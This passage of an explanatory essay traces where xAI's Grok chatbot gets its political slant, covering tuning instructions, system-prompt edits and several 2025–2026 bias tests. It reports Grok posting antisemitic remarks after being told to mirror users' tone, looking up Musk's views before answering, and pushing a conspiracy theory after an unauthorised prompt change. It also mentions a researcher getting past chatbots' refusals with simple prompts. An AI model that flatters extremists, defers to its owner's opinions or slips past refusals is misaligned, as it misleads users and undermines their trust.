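The experiments by Liu and colleagues roughly test this, although they weren't designed to. Some of the base models received supervised fine-tuning on an even mix of Democratic and Republican answers. If the pretraining text had left a strong left lean, it should have shown up on the 100 political questions that the tuning hadn't covered. On those questions, the Democratic agreement scores were 0.47 for Llama, 0.52 for Qwen and 0.41 for OLMo. Versions that reasoned before answering scored 0.57, 0.53 and 0.64.

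With so few questions, chance could move any of these scores by about 0.1, so they suggest at most a modest lean to the left. Tuning on evenly split political answers may also have reduced a lean that tuning on recipes and computer code would have left unchanged.

RightWingGPT shows that a developer can cheaply give a chatbot right-wing politics by tuning it, but it doesn't show that OpenAI gave ChatGPT left-wing ones. Similarly, the experiment with Chinese state media doesn't show that Grok got its politics from the web. To find out how much tuning changed a particular chatbot's politics, someone would have to compare its base model with the finished product.

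### The test nobody seems to have run

Half of that comparison has been possible for Grok since xAI released the Grok-1 base model. Testing the base model's politics would be the most direct check available on what Musk told Peterson, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

In *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?*, Asif, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested the model's mathematics, general knowledge and toxicity for the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, but not its politics. Its continuations of provocative prompts were about as toxic as those of Mixtral, another open model, and more toxic than GPT-4's. Grok-1 has 314 billion parameters and needed eight high-end graphics processors, and it ran so slowly that the team covered only three subjects of a standard knowledge test. The hardware it needs and its slow speed may be one reason why nobody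 has since tested its politics.

A political questionnaire would probably fail on Grok-1 for the same reasons it failed on other base models. Asking it to complete unfinished sentences like Tam's would be more informative, especially on the subjects that Grok's first users complained about. If Grok-1 mostly completed them with left-leaning text, that would support Musk's explanation. If its completions leaned left and right about equally often, xAI's own tuning would become a more likely cause.

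## What happened when xAI tried to change Grok's politics?

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, fourteen months after Musk promised to move the chatbot towards neutrality. Users soon found that it still gave progressive answers and was harsh about both Musk and Donald Trump, and people on AI forums disagreed about why. One view was that xAI had tried to overcome what the model learned from the internet and couldn't. The opposing view was that xAI hadn't tried, since almost anyone can get a chatbot to talk like a Republican. On this account, Musk believed that rival companies had made their chatbots "woke" on purpose and told his staff not to do the same. They used ordinary preference training, and the lean appeared anyway.

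The second account was presented as a guess. RightWingGPT supports the account's premise that moving a chatbot to the right is easy. But its story about Musk doesn't fit the evidence very well, because he had already blamed the internet in December 2023, and by the time Grok 3 came out, xAI was giving political instructions to the people who tuned it.

### What xAI told its tutors

In February 2025 Business Insider reported on the documents that xAI gave its AI tutors, who review and correct Grok's answers during tuning. xAI asked the tutors to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", according to a summary by CBS News. Grok was not to "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias" or claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they don't. The tutors also had to challenge Grok's answers on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics, according to Built In's *Everything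 You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok*.

So xAI did try to change Grok's politics, at a stage where a developer can change a chatbot a great deal. The rule about false balance gave the tutors a good deal of power, because they had to decide which debates really have two sides.

It isn't clear that the tuning worked. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and a colleague put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, including xAI. More than 10,000 Americans then rated the political slant of the answers, according to Stanford's business school. On 18 of the questions, Republicans and Democrats alike saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. One of the researchers writes in *AI's Political Architecture* that the study covered major models released by late summer 2025, and that the raters judged Grok the most left-wing. Grok might have been rated further left without the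 tutors' efforts, but they hadn't made it stand out from its rivals in the way Musk wanted.

### Rewriting the system prompt

xAI also changed the system prompt repeatedly. In February 2025 users noticed a new line telling Grok to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Trump spreading misinformation. Babuschkin wrote that a former OpenAI employee who hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" had made the change. He added that xAI reversed it once people pointed it out, and that Musk had no part in it, as Fortune (2025) reported.

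In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed another unauthorised change, according to Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025).

The changes in July followed public complaints by Musk. In June, a user had objected to Grok's answer that right-wing violence in the United States "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). xAI also told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

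Some fixes targeted individual answers. When Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk wrote that he would "fix that by morning". The new answer was "low fertility rates", a favourite concern of his, according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and looked for the cause by experimenting with Grok's instructions, including removing parts of them. It blamed three lines, which Willison (2025) quotes: that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and that it should reply "just like a human". None of these is the line about politically incorrect claims that Czopek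 describes.

PC Gamer reported Musk's explanation that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please". An instruction to match the tone of a post would indeed make Grok more extreme when extremists wrote to it. The episode is therefore probably better evidence of Grok's imitation of users than of its position between left and right.

### The New York Times test

The New York Times measured how the prompt changes affected Grok's politics more generally. Through the API, which lets developers query a model directly, its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They recreated earlier versions of Grok by supplying the system prompts that xAI had used on different dates, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* explains. As long as the underlying model was the same,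 any difference in the answers between dates came from those prompts.

One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". With the 6 July prompt, it said that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData (2025). Grok still leaned left on social issues as a whole.

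According to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, xAI's first update after the antisemitic posts shifted Grok's answers significantly to the left, and the company reversed that within days. Under the instructions of 8 July, Grok said the number of genders was "potentially infinite", but under those of 11 July, which told it not to "blindly trust" the mainstream media, it dismissed that idea as "subjective fluff" and answered that there are two.

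A system prompt can therefore reverse a single answer in three days, but it's a clumsy way to change a whole set of opinions. Francis's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* quotes the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who told the Times "It's not that easy to control" and pointed out that Grok still criticised Musk every day.

The most useful comparison for Musk's 2023 claim is with a version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses without these instructions. On the same questions, its answers were much more neutral, and similar to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The Decoder concludes that the public Grok's slant to the right came from deliberate editorial choices. It also means that, after a year and a half of work, Grok without its system prompt was again close to ChatGPT, which is where Rozado's chart had put it in December 2023. (Whether that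 position is neutral depends on who is judging. The American raters thought nearly all such models leaned left.)

This could help explain why the raters placed Grok on the left in a year when the Times found it moving right. The two results are compatible if the raters saw answers Grok produced without the instructions xAI used on X. But the test can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of tuning, because the business version had gone through both.

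### The plan to rewrite the training text

Musk still blamed the pretraining data. In June 2025 he announced that xAI would use its next model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then retrain on the result. He wrote that there was "far too much garbage in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data". He had given Peterson the same explanation, but now he extended it to every company's models and proposed a remedy.

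Musk asked X users to contribute "divisive facts", which he described as "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Some replies offered Holocaust denial and other conspiracy theories, according to Axios. CBS News notes that nobody outside xAI knows whether it used any of the suggestions, or how it checked them.

Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who worked at Twitter until Musk fired her, told Axios that changing the training data was the most obvious way to steer a model. She thought this would be fairly expensive but that xAI might well try it. The experiments on pretraining text, including the one with Grokipedia articles, suggest that it could work.

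However, Musk wanted a model trained on the "garbage" to identify and correct it. If Grok leaned left, it could pass that lean on to the corrected text, much as the partisan versions of Llama passed on theirs through answers to maths problems, unless xAI had first removed the lean by tuning or instructions.

It is unclear whether xAI carried out the plan. Musk had suggested that the model rewriting the corpus might be called Grok 4, so any model trained on the new version would have to come later. xAI's summary of Grok 4.5's training content is too general to show whether it included a rewritten corpus. So there is no public before-and-after test of the one remedy aimed directly at the cause Musk named.

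### Grok looks up Musk's opinion

Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering. When asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, it first searched Musk's posts on X. When asked about the New York mayoral election, it checked the polls and then Musk's latest posts, which didn't mention the race. It still wrote that some proposals by the Democratic candidate, Zohran Mamdani, "could conflict with Elon's vision", according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. In AFP's own tests, Grok looked up Musk's views only for certain questions and left him out of most answers.

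Nobody seems to have instructed Grok to treat Musk's views as a guide to its own. Willison thought it did so because it "knows" that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI. The Decoder reports that when the question was "who should one" support instead of "who do you" support, Grok gave a longer answer that drew on a range of sources and included arguments for and against.

xAI gave much the same explanation. The model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then looked for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could fall in line with the company. The company's fix was another addition to the system prompt, quoted by Willison (2025), which told Grok to rely on its "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

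Musk's 2023 explanation leaves out this source of political slant. The opinion comes from a few posts the model selects while answering, rather than from the bulk of the web or anything a tutor rewarded.

### Where Grok stands in 2026

Musk has described Grok as committed to "political neutrality". In 2026 an xAI spokesperson told Fox News that Grok 4.20 was "the only non-woke AI in existence". Fox News also described a post in which several chatbots had to say yes or no when asked whether Trump was right to authorise a strike on Iran. Grok answered yes, ChatGPT answered no, and Gemini and Claude replied that the matter was too nuanced for a yes or no.

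Independent testers agree that Grok differs from its rivals, but not that it is neutral. Brookings, a US research institute, gave seven chatbots political quizzes and found that only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington shifted.

The Washington Post tested the newer Grok 4.3 in June 2026, using questions that researchers had designed to bring out political leanings. It queried the models through their APIs, without personal information about a user, and limited answers to 30 words, according to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model tested, but it still gave answers with only left-leaning arguments more often than answers with only right-leaning ones, The Decoder reports. All the chatbots leaned left overall, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal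 Bias*. One of them, Arya, made left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones, although the right-wing network Gab says it built Arya on "conservative principles".

A 30-word limit leaves little room for balance, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 still presented both sides in 57% of its answers and only the left's in the other 43%. The Decoder suggests that Grok leans left because xAI trained it on the same data as other chatbots or on those chatbots' outputs. Musk and Babuschkin gave a similar explanation in December 2023.

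Four months later, a test of voting advice seemed to show the opposite. Convovo, a design studio led by the Cornell University professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in the American midterm elections. The researchers required a single name and included the instruction "Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." They used the APIs with web search on and asked about each of 479 races three times. The press reported that Grok picked Republicans 92% of the time and GPT picked Democrats 97% of the time. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) gives counts showing that those percentages leave out refusals and other candidates.

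| Answer | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Republican | 952 | 29 |
| Democrat | 86 | 1,082 |
| Refused | 375 | 313 |
| Independent or other | 24 | 13 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

Grok chose a Republican in about 66% of all its answers, and GPT chose a Democrat in about 75% of all its answers. Grok picked the Republican even in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts, and GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026), which summarises TechCrunch's report.

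OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and a prompt that explicitly demanded a recommendation, so it didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The consumer apps for both models did refuse the same question. Parikh replied that he could get past those refusals with simple prompts, and that the resulting recommendations largely matched his earlier results. An audit of 160 people's own ChatGPT accounts, Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), supports OpenAI's point about ordinary use. ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. None of this explains why two models given the same demand split so sharply by party.

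Grok's politics came partly from what it read in its searches. X appeared in the search results for 41% of its answers, a Christian conservative voter guide in 39%, and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. Grok also used nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. It searched for the candidates' positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy, while GPT searched more for their positions on healthcare and abortion.

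At TechCrunch's request, Parikh repeated the test on 30 races without web search. GPT still picked the Democrat in 24. Grok declined to choose in 27 and picked the Democrat in the other three. When Parikh ran all 479 races without search, Grok refused all three times in 441 races, and GPT did so in 43. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is "in the weights" (the model's parameters), while Grok's comes from its search pattern.

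That goes a little too far for Grok. Refusing to answer doesn't show that a model has no preference, just as failing a questionnaire doesn't show that a base model has none. The full run also listed the candidates' names and parties, which the main test hadn't, so search wasn't the only change. Something must also lead Grok to search as it does. Every request to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens of extra input that the researchers hadn't written and couldn't see. Parikh suspects hidden instructions, though nobody outside the company knows what the text contained. Tuning could also have taught Grok what to look for.

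Grok doesn't always rely on conservative sources, either. For *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models a simple, open question about each of the 35 Senate races every day for the 18 days up to the election. Grok used the *New York Times* more than any other news outlet to answer that question.
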